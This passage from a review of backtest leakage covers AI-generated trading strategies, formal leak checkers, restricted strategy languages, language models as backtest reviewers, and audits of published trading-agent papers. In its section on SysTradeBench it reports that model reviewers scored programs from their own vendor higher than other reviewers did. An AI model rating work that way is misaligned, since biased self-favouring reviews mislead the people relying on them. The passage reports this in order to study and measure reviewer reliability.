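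Fonseca proves that an accepted pipeline can't leak, on any data and at any time, if four conditions hold. The source data must carry correct availability times, later rows must never become available before earlier ones, code that combines short bars must not include any bar after the new bar's close, and each calculation must depend only on its stated inputs. The proof doesn't cover a calculation that draws random numbers, reads the clock or opens a file, so non-determinism undermines the proof as well as the tests.

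The check is fast. On pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps, doubling the number of steps roughly doubled the time. In Fonseca's first implementation, each doubling multiplied the time by about 2.6 because of an inefficient routine, which Fonseca then replaced. Only complicated availability times are still slow to check. A deeply nested expression with 128 parts took about a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for an ordinary strategy.

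Models write Python, but the proof applies to a Python program only if somebody rewrites it in Fonseca's language or describes it accurately in that language. If the description omits a `bfill()` call, the checker will approve a pipeline that differs from the one that runs. Fonseca leaves automatic translation from existing backtesting frameworks to future work.

### The comparison on 53 pipelines

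Fonseca compared the checker with two tests on 53 pipelines, 33 with a leak and 20 without. Fonseca confirmed each leak by recording a date and a change to the data that alter the decision.

| Method | Leaks missed, of 33 | Clean pipelines rejected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered-future test | 18 | 0 |
| Window test | 33 | 0 |
| Fonseca's checker | 0 | 15 |

Fonseca built the leaks to be hard for the tests to find. Some occur only between the dates at which the altered-future test samples the program. Others depend on whether a future value crosses a threshold, and the test's standard alteration doesn't move the value across it, as with the higher prices on day 2 of the six-price example. A third group gives future values an earlier timestamp.

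The miss rates of 55% and 100% therefore don't measure how often these tests miss leaks in ordinary code. The centred average above shows that a window test can catch a common leak if one window ends on the right day. The 55% rate also applies only to one choice of dates and alterations. Testing every decision date would eliminate the misses caused by sampling dates, and larger alterations in both directions would catch many of the threshold cases.

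Fonseca had already proved that the checker accepts no leaking pipeline, so its perfect score is not very surprising. The experiment mainly tests whether the software implements the proof correctly. With only 33 cases, the statistical upper limit on the checker's miss rate is about 9%.

The 15 wrongly rejected pipelines are artificial too. Some subtract a future value from itself, which always gives zero, and others pass a future value to a calculation that ignores it. The checker doesn't look inside calculations, so it treats the future value as if it affects the result. It accepted the other five clean pipelines, which needed only a correct comparison of availability times. Few traders would subtract a future value from itself, so the 75% rejection rate is probably far too high for real strategies, but nobody has measured the real rate.

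Fonseca also tested pipelines based on real market data, covering company accounts, weekly releases, intraday bars and a list of surviving companies. The checker accepted all four clean versions and rejected all five leaky ones. An independent altered-future test found no leak in the accepted versions and confirmed four of the five leaks. It missed the one in the weekly releases because the delay before publication was short and the decision did not change on any of the sampled dates.

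Those figures come from licensed data that Fonseca cannot share. The published software includes artificial data that reproduce the pattern of results, so others can check the method but not the original numbers. There were also only four accepted pipelines, all already in the checker's own language.

### Limiting what the model can write

Gencay's system for AI-written strategies uses a more restrictive language than Fonseca's and needs no separate proof for each program. The model can only pick from a register of features and operations. The register also includes the feature that Gencay used for the planted strategy, which contains the next day's return. A flag excludes that feature from the model's options, and the server checks the same flag before it accepts a request. A separate audit rejects any strategy that uses outside events without a publication delay.

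With such a menu, GPT-4.1 produced 99 valid proposals out of 100, compared with 0 of 60 without checks along the way. Claude Sonnet 5 had 20 of its 100 proposals rejected, 16 for using a feature role twice and 4 for being empty. None of these rejections involved look-ahead, so the counts measure how usable the system is. The system's protection against leaks comes from the contents of the register.

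Guo and colleagues adopted a restricted language for AQuA after the leak in which the model divided the day's volume so far by its final total. Another model had reviewed that code and approved it. The system's language model now builds trading signals from raw fields, such as prices and volume, and a fixed set of operators. One kind of operator compares different shares at the same moment, and another summarises a trailing window for one share. The model can also use arithmetic and conditions. One of their examples is

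$$\text{rank}(\text{corr}(r, v, 20)) - \text{rank}(\text{std}(r, 20)),$$

where $r$ is the daily return and $v$ the daily volume. It ranks shares by the correlation between return and volume over 20 days, then subtracts their rank by volatility over the same period.

No such formula can look ahead, whatever its length, because no operator uses data from later than the time at which it is evaluated. The correlation at time *t* uses returns and volumes up to *t*. The ranking uses only the correlations at *t*, and subtracting another ranking of the same kind brings in no later data. At noon, a formula can use the day's volume so far but not its final total.

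In a separate part of AQuA that develops forecasting models, the language model may only edit a configuration. It can choose the network's components, the training settings, and one of several fixed ways to split the data, but it can't write the code that loads the data or calculates the score.

### What the restrictions cost

The strategy in SysTradeBench that buys after unusual price falls must sell if it loses 10%, so it needs the purchase price. AQuA's language takes market data and produces scores for shares, with no obvious way to use the price of an earlier purchase. Gencay's system has a rule engine that records whether it holds a share and can apply separate conditions for buying and selling. But it calculates those conditions from market features, so a 10% loss limit measured from the purchase price would probably need a new component.

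Gencay also left news and company accounts out of the main searches to make them easier to reproduce, which excluded whole types of strategies. No comparison search used unrestricted code, so it is unclear whether the menu excluded anything valuable.

A restricted language looks worth its limits for a large automated search, where even a low leak rate makes it likely that the winning strategy leaks. The language rules out look-ahead in every candidate. A trader who wants one particular strategy gains less from it. If the strategy doesn't fit the language, the trader can run ordinary code and test it by altering the prices after each decision date, which is practical for daily data.

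The approaches also work well together. Before any model uses a restricted language, a developer can test each of its operators at every date, with both higher and lower future prices.

### Leaks that remain

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that correct timing still depends on the operators, the source timestamps and how the data is prepared. Suppose a field called `vwap`, the volume-weighted average price, held the whole day's average and the database attached it to every minute of that day. Every formula that used the field before the close would leak future data, even if all the operators were correct.

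The choice of stocks can leak future information in the same way. Gencay's system reselects its stocks as the backtest moves forward, but it draws them from a current list of 453, only eight of which left the market during the sample. Fonseca's checker can reject a list of survivors if the data record when each company's survival became known. An ordinary list of names doesn't include these dates, so someone has to add them.

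None of these methods removes the model's memory of the test period or controls how people use the test results. AQuA returns only validation scores to the model during a search, but Guo and colleagues concede that a person with access to the stored data could look at the final test window. No technical barrier enforces the window's isolation, so they treat it as something to audit.

The fill price needs a separate check. Fonseca's requirement covers only the trading decision, so even when a program provably never uses future data, a badly written backtest engine can still fill its order at the same closing price that was used to compute the signal.

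## Language models as reviewers of backtests

Reading a backtest can reveal faults that an altered-future test doesn't cover, such as an order filled at the same closing price used to compute the signal, or a list of shares chosen with hindsight. A language model can read a backtest in seconds, but it can miss a leak, as did the model that approved AQuA's volume feature.

A reviewer that objected to every program would have caught that leak, but its warnings would be useless. A fair test therefore needs clean backtests as well as flawed ones, and it needs two figures. Recall, $R$, is the share of flawed backtests in which the reviewer finds the flaw. The false-positive rate, $F$, is the share of clean backtests in which it reports a flaw anyway. If a share $p$ of all backtests is flawed, the share of warnings that are correct is

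$$\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)F}.$$

Suppose a reviewer flags every flawed program and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. Its warnings are correct 83% of the time in a test set where half the programs are flawed, but only 9% of the time in a search where 2% are flawed.

### Forty-eight matched pairs

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* measures both figures on 48 pairs of synthetic backtests. The two backtests in a pair share the same strategy, dates and code style, but one contains a planted flaw. There are six pairs for each of eight flaw types:

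- look-ahead
- survivorship bias
- data snooping, or testing many ideas on the same data
- preprocessing that uses the whole sample
- training examples whose outcomes overlap in time
- unrealistic fills or costs
- fitting a strategy to one kind of market
- choosing stop-losses or rule variants by their results

Each backtest exists both as a text description and as code. The clean versions include the safeguards a careful researcher would add, such as explicit trading costs and a gap between training and test data.

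The benchmark uses three prompts. The open prompt doesn't specify which flaws to look for, the second lists the eight types, and the third lists them and includes a note that clean backtests are common. DeepSeek V4 Flash reviewed text and code under all three prompts, and three other models reviewed only the code, for a total of 1,440 reviews.

| Model | Prompt | Format | Flaws found, of 48 | Clean backtests flagged, of 48 |
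|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | Text | 39 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | Code | 35 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | List of flaws | Text | 48 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | List of flaws | Code | 48 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | List, clean code common | Text | 48 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | List, clean code common | Code | 48 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | List, clean code common | Code | 42 | 0 |
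| GPT-4.1 mini | List, clean code common | Code | 48 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | List, clean code common | Code | 48 | 38 |

With the open prompt, DeepSeek flagged 94% of the clean programs but identified only 73% of the planted flaws. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the flaw's label or a listed synonym. Since planting a flaw is very unlikely to have made a program look safer, many of the 13 misses were probably warnings that named the wrong flaw.

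DeepSeek's misses were concentrated in a few types of fault. In code, it found all six cases each of look-ahead, survivorship bias and data snooping, but only two of six strategies fitted to one kind of market. It caught whole-sample preprocessing, the fault in the earlier scaling example, in one of six programs and none of six text descriptions. Calling this fault "look-ahead" would be reasonable, but the scorer may have counted that answer as a miss.

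Listing the flaws fixed all of these misses, but the list contained exactly the flaws planted in the benchmark, and a real program may have a flaw that isn't on the list.

The false alarms often cited code meant to prevent the reported flaw. One review listed unrealistic costs but cited a line that charged 0.1% per trade plus slippage. Another listed overlapping outcomes but cited the code that kept them apart. The benchmark's simple rule-based checker did worse, flagging every clean program while finding a quarter of the flaws.

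Text descriptions caused fewer false alarms than code, but they can't replace the code because a description may omit the error, as with AQuA's volume feature.

Zero false alarms on 48 clean programs is an encouraging but imprecise result, because the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs up to 7.4%. In a batch of 1,000 programs, of which 20 leak, a reviewer with a 7.4% false-alarm rate would raise about 73 false alarms alongside 20 correct warnings. At GPT-4o mini's rate, there would be 776 false alarms. Three of the four models found every flaw under the third prompt, so their recall does not show this difference.

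### Confidence and tone

Among reviews with a stated confidence above 0.85, the models flagged 35% of the clean backtests, so discarding the less confident warnings would not have solved the problem of false alarms.

Asking for a tougher reviewer made the reviews slightly less accurate. With the third prompt, DeepSeek flagged no clean programs when told to act as an auditor, five as a sceptical reviewer and six as a risk manager. As a risk manager, it also missed two flaws.

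As an auditor, DeepSeek cited the right lines in all 48 flawed programs, but only 42 of its suggested fixes suited the flaw. The scorer looked for particular keywords in each fix, so it may have rejected some good ones.

### Planted flaws may be easier to find

The benchmark's published example of planted look-ahead uses `shift(-1)` and stores the result in a variable called `future_ret`, so a simple word search would find it. The benchmark also grades its flaws by difficulty, but the grades don't seem to capture what makes a flaw hard for a model to find. With the open prompt, DeepSeek found 12 of 16 obvious flaws and 12 of 16 subtle ones.

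*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and natural bugs in hardware code. Twelve language models reviewed the same 42 circuit designs, once with a planted bug and once with a bug that had arisen when a language model wrote the code. The models missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in only 9 of 504. A planted bug often changes a single symbol, while a natural one sits in plausible-looking code written by a model.

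Recall can fall much further on code that has already passed some tests. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected 110 short Python programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A model reviewer caught 10.7% of them in one reading. With eight readings combined, it caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. Many of the missed bugs involved behaviour that the task description did not specify, so these figures partly reflect unclear tasks.

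A harness's gates likewise remove the easiest faults before a backtest reaches a reviewer, so the perfect scores on planted flaws probably overstate how well a reviewer would find the faults that remain.

### Records with no defect, one or two

A program can also have several faults at once. Xue studied this in the second half of the paper on replaying recorded model responses through two engines. The reviewers read logs of agents' actions instead of strategy code and had to list every broken rule.

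The first version of the test gave misleading results. Some records were meant to contain one defect plus a distraction, but the distraction broke a second rule that was missing from the answer key, so reviewers who reported it lost points for a correct finding. Reviewers also found the intended defect less often in these records, which Xue at first took as a preference for another reading of the same step.

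Another problem was that the prompts specified exactly one altered record, or a single defect in exactly one step. Correcting the answer key removed the unfair penalty, but it was still unclear whether the reviewers had stopped at one finding because of these hints.

Xue therefore built 100 new sets of three matched records, with zero, one and two defects. In one set, no share may exceed 35% of the portfolio, and the log must note any change that the risk check makes to the agent's order. The versions differ as follows:

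- The clean version follows both rules.
- In the version with one defect, the agent asks for 56% and the log approves it with no note of a reduction, which breaks the limit.
- In the version with two defects, the agent asks for 28% but the log still approves 56%, so there is also an unexplained change.

The new prompt said that a record might contain zero, one or several defects. Two models reviewed all 300 records once each.

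| Result | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records with at least one reported defect, of 100 | 98 | 45 |
| Two-defect records with both defects found, of 100 | 78 | 23 |
| Two-defect records with both found and nothing else reported, of 100 | 21 | 7 |
| All records with exactly the right list, of 300 | 29 | 108 |
| Share of reported defects that were real | 14.9% | 19.9% |

DeepSeek has a large lead in the second row, but its recall and precision imply that it reported about six defects per record, when the records contained one on average. A program that always returned an empty list would get the 100 clean records exactly right, more than DeepSeek's 29 and almost as many as GLM-5's 108.

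Adding a second defect usually made the first harder to find. Xue compared the two reviewers on three sources of records, and recall for the first defect fell in five of the six combinations of reviewer and source. The median drop across all six was 27 percentage points. Three of the drops remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest drop was on logs of tool use, where GLM-5's recall fell from 100% to 47.5%.

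The test's design affected the direction of one result. On the old tool-use records, DeepSeek's recall fell from 97% to 78% when a second defect was present. On the new records, it rose from 90% to 95%, a difference that could be chance. DeepSeek also flagged nearly all clean records, which the old test couldn't have shown because it had no results for them.

It is worth reviewing a backtest program again after fixing a reported fault, because one fault, such as a missing lag, may have distracted the reviewer from another, such as an average computed over the whole sample.

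### Clean examples that are not clean

Errors in the answer key can also inflate the false-positive rate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reported that models often reject correct programs, and more often when the prompt asks for an explanation and a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit as correct.

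Under the audited labels, the models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. These rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels, because many of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections.

The same could be true of some of the 45 clean backtests that DeepSeek flagged, since "clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw. It is unlikely to be true of most of them, because in most of the benchmark's false alarms the reviewing model named the wrong flaw and cited a legitimate safeguard.

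### Model reviewers in SysTradeBench

Cao and colleagues also had language models review one another's trading programs. Across the 12 strategies, the models gave an average score of 6.7 out of 10, while the benchmark's automated analysis gave 6.1. The researchers conclude that the models overlook subtle reliability problems.

The two scores cover different dimensions, so comparing them doesn't support that conclusion. The model reviewers scored how well a program followed its description and controlled risk, while the automated analysis scored reliability and signs of robustness on later data. A program could deserve 6.7 for the first pair and 6.1 for the second.

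The scales also differ. Reviewers chose a number from 1 to 10, while most of the automated subscores, including the one for leakage, deduct points for specific faults. Another subscore deducts two points from programs with fewer than 50 lines, though length has little to do with whether the backtest is right.

The gap of 0.6 is also smaller than the differences between reviewers' average scores. GPT-5.1 and o3 averaged 6.8 to 7.0, while Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 averaged 8.0 to 8.3. Models scored programs from their own vendor 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than other reviewers did. Cao and colleagues exclude each model's reviews of its own programs from the final rankings, but this doesn't remove favouritism towards other models from the same vendor.

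None of these scores shows whether a model reviewer can find look-ahead, because leakage is part of the reliability score, which the models didn't assign. Testing this would require the benchmark to give the models and the automated checks the same programs, some with known leaks.

### What such a review is good for

The evidence on backtests themselves comes from small synthetic samples. With six examples of each flaw type, one extra detection changes recall for that type by 17 percentage points. The rigged-backtest benchmark also has no human baseline, because its planned set of 16 items for human reviewers was never completed, so it is unclear whether an experienced analyst would do better than the models or how much time a model would save.

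A model reviewer is most useful for suggesting where a person or a test should look. If it flags a line, an altered-future test can often show in two runs whether the flag is correct, so a false alarm wastes little effort. If it finds nothing, the program still needs the usual tests. Using its output to decide whether a backtest is valid would be harder to justify, since a reviewer like GPT-4o mini would reject most clean programs.

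Asking the model for an explanation and a fix seems worth the extra false alarms when someone will read the answer. At the corrected rates, Farrag estimates about two more false alarms per 100 programs if ten are defective. The reader also gets about nine fixes that pass the task's tests. The programs tested were short general-purpose functions, so the figures may be worse for a complete trading program.

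Model review also complements fixed checks because it can find different faults. In one of Dong's experiments, a check that traced reported numbers to their source files caught all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers. It caught none of the 25 reports in which someone had altered the report, the results file and the log so that they agreed, while the model flagged 23 of those. In a backtest, a model might flag the use of a list of today's largest companies, even if every price in the file is correct.

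A language model reviewing a backtest should see the logs and code from every trial as well as the final report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a language model to look for faults such as data leakage and selective reporting in AI-run research. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

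Anyone who plans to rely on a particular model can first test it on their own programs. They can take 50 that have passed the altered-future tests and a manual check, plant a leak in a copy of each, and give the model all 100 in random order. The result applies only to that model and prompt, so the test must be repeated if either changes.

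## How well published results guard against these faults

Testing someone else's backtest requires its code, data and logs, which few studies publish in usable form, so auditors have mostly counted which precautions papers report. A low count doesn't show that the results are inflated, because a paper that never mentions trading costs may still have deducted them, and a strategy tested without costs may still be profitable after them. Showing that a result is inflated requires retesting the same strategy with fewer of these faults, and the two tests must differ in only one fault to measure how much that fault adds.

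### A pre-registered audit of 91 papers

Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers from a curated collection of 233 on trading with language models in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*. Zhang also built the system in *Hard to Fool* and sells research tools in this area. Zhang pre-registered the audit, fixing the list of papers, the coding rules, five hypotheses and the analysis script before coding the papers.

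Language models coded the papers. They had to support each entry with a quotation, and a script confirmed that the quotation appeared in the paper. A second coder recoded 18 papers without seeing the first results, and agreed on costs in all of them and on leakage, trial counts and public code in 89%. Sixteen of the 91 papers had no trading test, which leaves 75.

| Precaution | Papers, of 75 | Share |
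|---|---|---|
| Deducted trading costs | 37 | 49% |
| Modelled those costs from market data | 7 | 9% |
| Controlled for the model's memory | 21 | 28% |
| Reported a trial count or a corrected result | 30 | 40% |
| Counted only repeated seeds | 13 | 17% |
| Counted the candidates searched | 10 | 13% |
| Corrected the result for the number of trials | 7 | 9% |
| Published code | 22 | 29% |
| Combined costs, a memory control and a trial count | 5 | 7% |

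Five papers had costs, memory controls and trial counts. If papers had adopted the three independently, about four would have had them all by chance, so the five are not evidence of a careful group that does everything right. Some of the five may also have counted only seeds, which measures variation between runs but not how many strategies someone tried.

Zhang reports that 98% of papers whose test may overlap the model's training data do nothing to control for it. This sounds worse than it is, because the 51 papers in this group exclude those that clearly used the usual control, which is to test after the training cutoff. Of the 51, 29 don't give enough information to date the cutoff, and Zhang did not look it up elsewhere. Across all 75 papers, 24 tested entirely after the cutoff and one more used another control, so at least a third had some protection from the model's memory.

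The audit's leakage field covers only that memory. It has no entry for a missing lag, a centred average, a trade filled at the same closing price that produced the signal, or a stock list limited to surviving companies, so even the five best papers could contain any of these errors.

Zhang also tried to find out whether papers with weaker precautions report higher Sharpe ratios, but only 13 papers had a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion. The median was 1.62 for the 11 that deducted costs and 3.46 for the two that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

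Even without leaks, the tests are too short to measure Sharpe ratios precisely. The median test window was 12 months, and the median of those 13 Sharpe ratios was 2.0. A one-year test has a standard error of about 1, so the 95% interval around 2.0 runs from roughly 0 to 4. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* reports a similar median interval width, 3.9, from actual runs.

Zhang proposes that every paper report at least six things:

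1. the dates of the test window and the number of assets
2. the main model, its training cutoff, and whether the test comes after it
3. the cost model, and the cost at which the result would vanish
4. the number of strategies, prompts or configurations searched
5. a statistic corrected for that number, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio
6. a comparison with a benchmark or with random choices from a similar portfolio

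The third item is easy to calculate and informative. If a strategy earns 10% before costs in a year and trades 100 times the value of its portfolio, a cost of 0.1% of each trade's value removes the whole profit.

The list doesn't include when orders fill, how much results vary between repeated runs, or any test for look-ahead in the code. Someone could truthfully complete all six lines for the six-price program even though its lag is missing.

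### Why the audits disagree

In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) examined 30 studies from January 2023 to May 2026. They marked an item as fully reported only if an informed reader could reconstruct or stress-test it. They combine full and partial reporting in their summary, but readers can count them separately using the codes for each study.

| Item | Fully reported | Partly reported | Not found |
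|---|---|---|---|
| Trading costs or turnover | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| When orders fill | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| Dated data split or point-in-time control | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Held-out test | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Code, prompts, data or similar material | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Either 47% of studies report costs or none do, depending on whether partial reporting counts. For fill times, 87% of studies give some information and 23% give enough. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* notes that many studies assume complete fills at the observed close without discussing the choice. These percentages are provisional because, according to Zhang, Yao and Zheng withhold them from a later version of their review until they have validated them.

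*Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), shows how much a survey's results depend on which papers it includes and how it codes them. Its first version, from May 2026, covered 19 trading studies and found an explicit cost model in only one. A revision added 61 studies from a later search, and 46 of those (75%) specified costs. Two of the original 19 studies used a dated split of the data, compared with 48 of the 61 added.

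Reporting probably didn't improve that much within a few months. The share of studies that described how orders were executed was almost the same in both groups, at 58% and 59%. Xia and colleagues point out that they searched for the two groups differently and coded the second in a single pass, whereas the first also had a targeted audit. Their combined figure of 59% for costs averages two rates that aren't comparable, so neither it nor the original "one in 19" is a reliable estimate for the whole field.

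The audits also use different criteria. Yao and Zheng accept clearly dated training and test periods as a control, even if the language model had read about both periods. Zhang would count the same paper as having no control for memory. On costs, Zhang checks whether the test deducted them, while Xia and colleagues look for a specified cost model. All three audits found that about half of studies deal with costs in some way, but they draw on the same young literature and their samples probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate samples.

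These reviews cover generated code much less well. Only 11 of the 91 papers Zhang reviews are about alpha mining, in which a model writes formulas for predicting returns, while 50 are about agents. Xia and colleagues treat BacktestBench and Backtrader-Bench as background and exclude both from their percentages. The low share of papers that control for the model's memory matters less for a saved program, which can't consult the model at every trade. Failure to report the number of trials matters more, because a model can write hundreds of candidates in an afternoon.

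### What papers describe and what their code does

Even a complete report can be wrong. Fonseca notes that a checklist records what authors attest and cannot verify that their pipeline does it.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, rated 15 published trading designs and then compared the code of the seven that had released it with their descriptions. Four releases lacked a component that the paper or documentation described, such as QuantAgent's risk agent. Ratings based on the code matched those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases. In the others, the code rated sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the paper.

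Those ratings measure resistance to market crashes and attacks, so the 38% mismatch rate is weak evidence of how often papers misdescribe their data handling. The finding more relevant to leakage is that two of the seven releases run model-written code directly on the host computer, without a sandbox that could keep it from reading later prices.

Outsiders can rarely check for these faults by running the code. Xia and colleagues found a public repository for 35 of the 80 studies they reviewed, but only two had code that would run, and both had gaps. None supplied a full package with data, fixed library versions and the complete evaluation. An altered-future test needs a working program, so outsiders cannot run one for most of this literature.

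### Longer tests and tighter controls

Another way to judge published results is to repeat them under harder conditions. FINSABER, a backtesting framework that Li, Kim and colleagues published in 2025, re-ran strategies in which a language model decides when to buy and sell. The new tests covered two decades and more than 100 assets. According to Zhang, the strategies' previously reported advantage largely disappeared.

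That is evidence that the earlier results were too good, but it doesn't show that leakage was the reason. Most of those two decades came before the models' training cutoffs, so any useful memory should have helped the models in the longer test too. More likely, the original results were too good because the tests covered a few assets in a favourable period. Of the 54 papers in Zhang's audit that state how many assets they used, 20 used ten or fewer.

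The benchmark rta-bench-1 controls for more faults at once by using correctly timed news, filling orders at the next open, including trading costs and checking for look-ahead. It also calculates each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent's exposure to the whole market and to small, growth and recently rising shares would have earned. In 91 runs of six models, no alpha was statistically significant. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

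The results for 2022 show why the adjustment matters. The S&P 500 fund lost 18.6% that year, while the six models' average returns in the blind runs ranged from −8.4% to +1.4%. The agents kept more than half their money out of shares on average, and anyone who did that would have lost much less than the fund. Their lead of at least ten percentage points would look impressive in a paper that tested only 2022, but in the rising market of 2026 the same caution left them between 4 and 13 points behind.

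The agents' individual choices were no better. The benchmark compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector, and the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. Two of the models also traded without headlines, and their returns and decisions were about as good as with them.

One run is too short to rule out a useful strategy. Alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year in a typical run, so an agent with a true alpha of 5% would have only about an 11% chance of a significant result. The average over all runs is more informative, and it leaves little room for a large common advantage. It applies to these six models with the benchmark's own prompts, however. The study didn't re-run any published system, so it can't show how far a particular published return was inflated. (Differences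 between seeds, described earlier, are another reason not to rely on a single run.)

### Changing one convention at a time

Directly measuring how much a fault inflates a backtest's results requires two backtests that are identical except for that fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this comparison in *When Alpha Disappears*. They start from a clean procedure that computes its inputs after the close, buys at the next open and holds the top tenth of shares by predicted return. They then break one rule, keep everything else the same, and record the change in the Sharpe ratio after a trading cost of 0.05%.

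They did this for 439 large US companies and 186 Chinese ones, with yearly tests from 2016 to 2024. They made forecasts over 5 and 20 days using six methods, from a simple momentum rule to neural networks. The table summarises the 24 combinations of market, method and forecast period. The clean Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.20 to 0.93.

| Rule broken | Smallest change in Sharpe ratio | Median | Largest |
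|---|---|---|---|
| Centred windows replace trailing ones | 0.0 | +14.6 | +21.8 |
| Orders fill at the day's open, using that day's full bar | +4.3 | +12.7 | +26.2 |
| Inputs are scaled over the whole sample | −0.14 | 0.00 | +0.38 |
| Links between shares use later returns | −0.23 | +0.01 | +0.37 |
| Orders fill at the same close as the signal | −0.31 | +0.02 | +0.48 |

Two of the faults give mediocre strategies impossibly good results, while the other three make little consistent difference. To confirm the source of the first gain, the researchers altered later prices for one method in 2024. This changed the results of the version with centred windows but not those of the clean version.

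The momentum rule is the closest to a simple trading program. It ranks shares by their return over the last 20 days, so centred windows didn't affect it. Filling orders at the open raised its Sharpe ratio from about 0.5 to about 6, because a share that rises today also moves up in today's ranking, and the faulty test records the purchase before the rise. A missing lag works in much the same way.

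These small effects may be larger in other strategies. Whole-sample scaling probably did little here because the portfolios depend on how shares rank against each other, and rescaling an input hardly changes the order. A program that buys below a fixed threshold is more exposed, like the rule that bought below the whole-sample mean of the six prices. Filling orders at the close that produced the signal mattered little for forecasts based on daily prices, but it can matter much more when a backtest also misdates evening news, as it did for the headline rule described earlier.

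The large figures come from faults that affect hundreds of shares every day. An occasional error in a generated program would usually add far less. The benchmark also doesn't fully reconstruct which companies belonged to each index at the time, so survivorship bias may have raised even the clean results.

None of the six methods is a language model, and people wrote the test code. The figures measure the effect of particular faults under particular conditions, so they can't be subtracted from the Sharpe ratio of a published trading agent. But the design would suit generated code well. A harness could take a saved program with a known leak, correct only the line that causes it, and run both versions on the same data.
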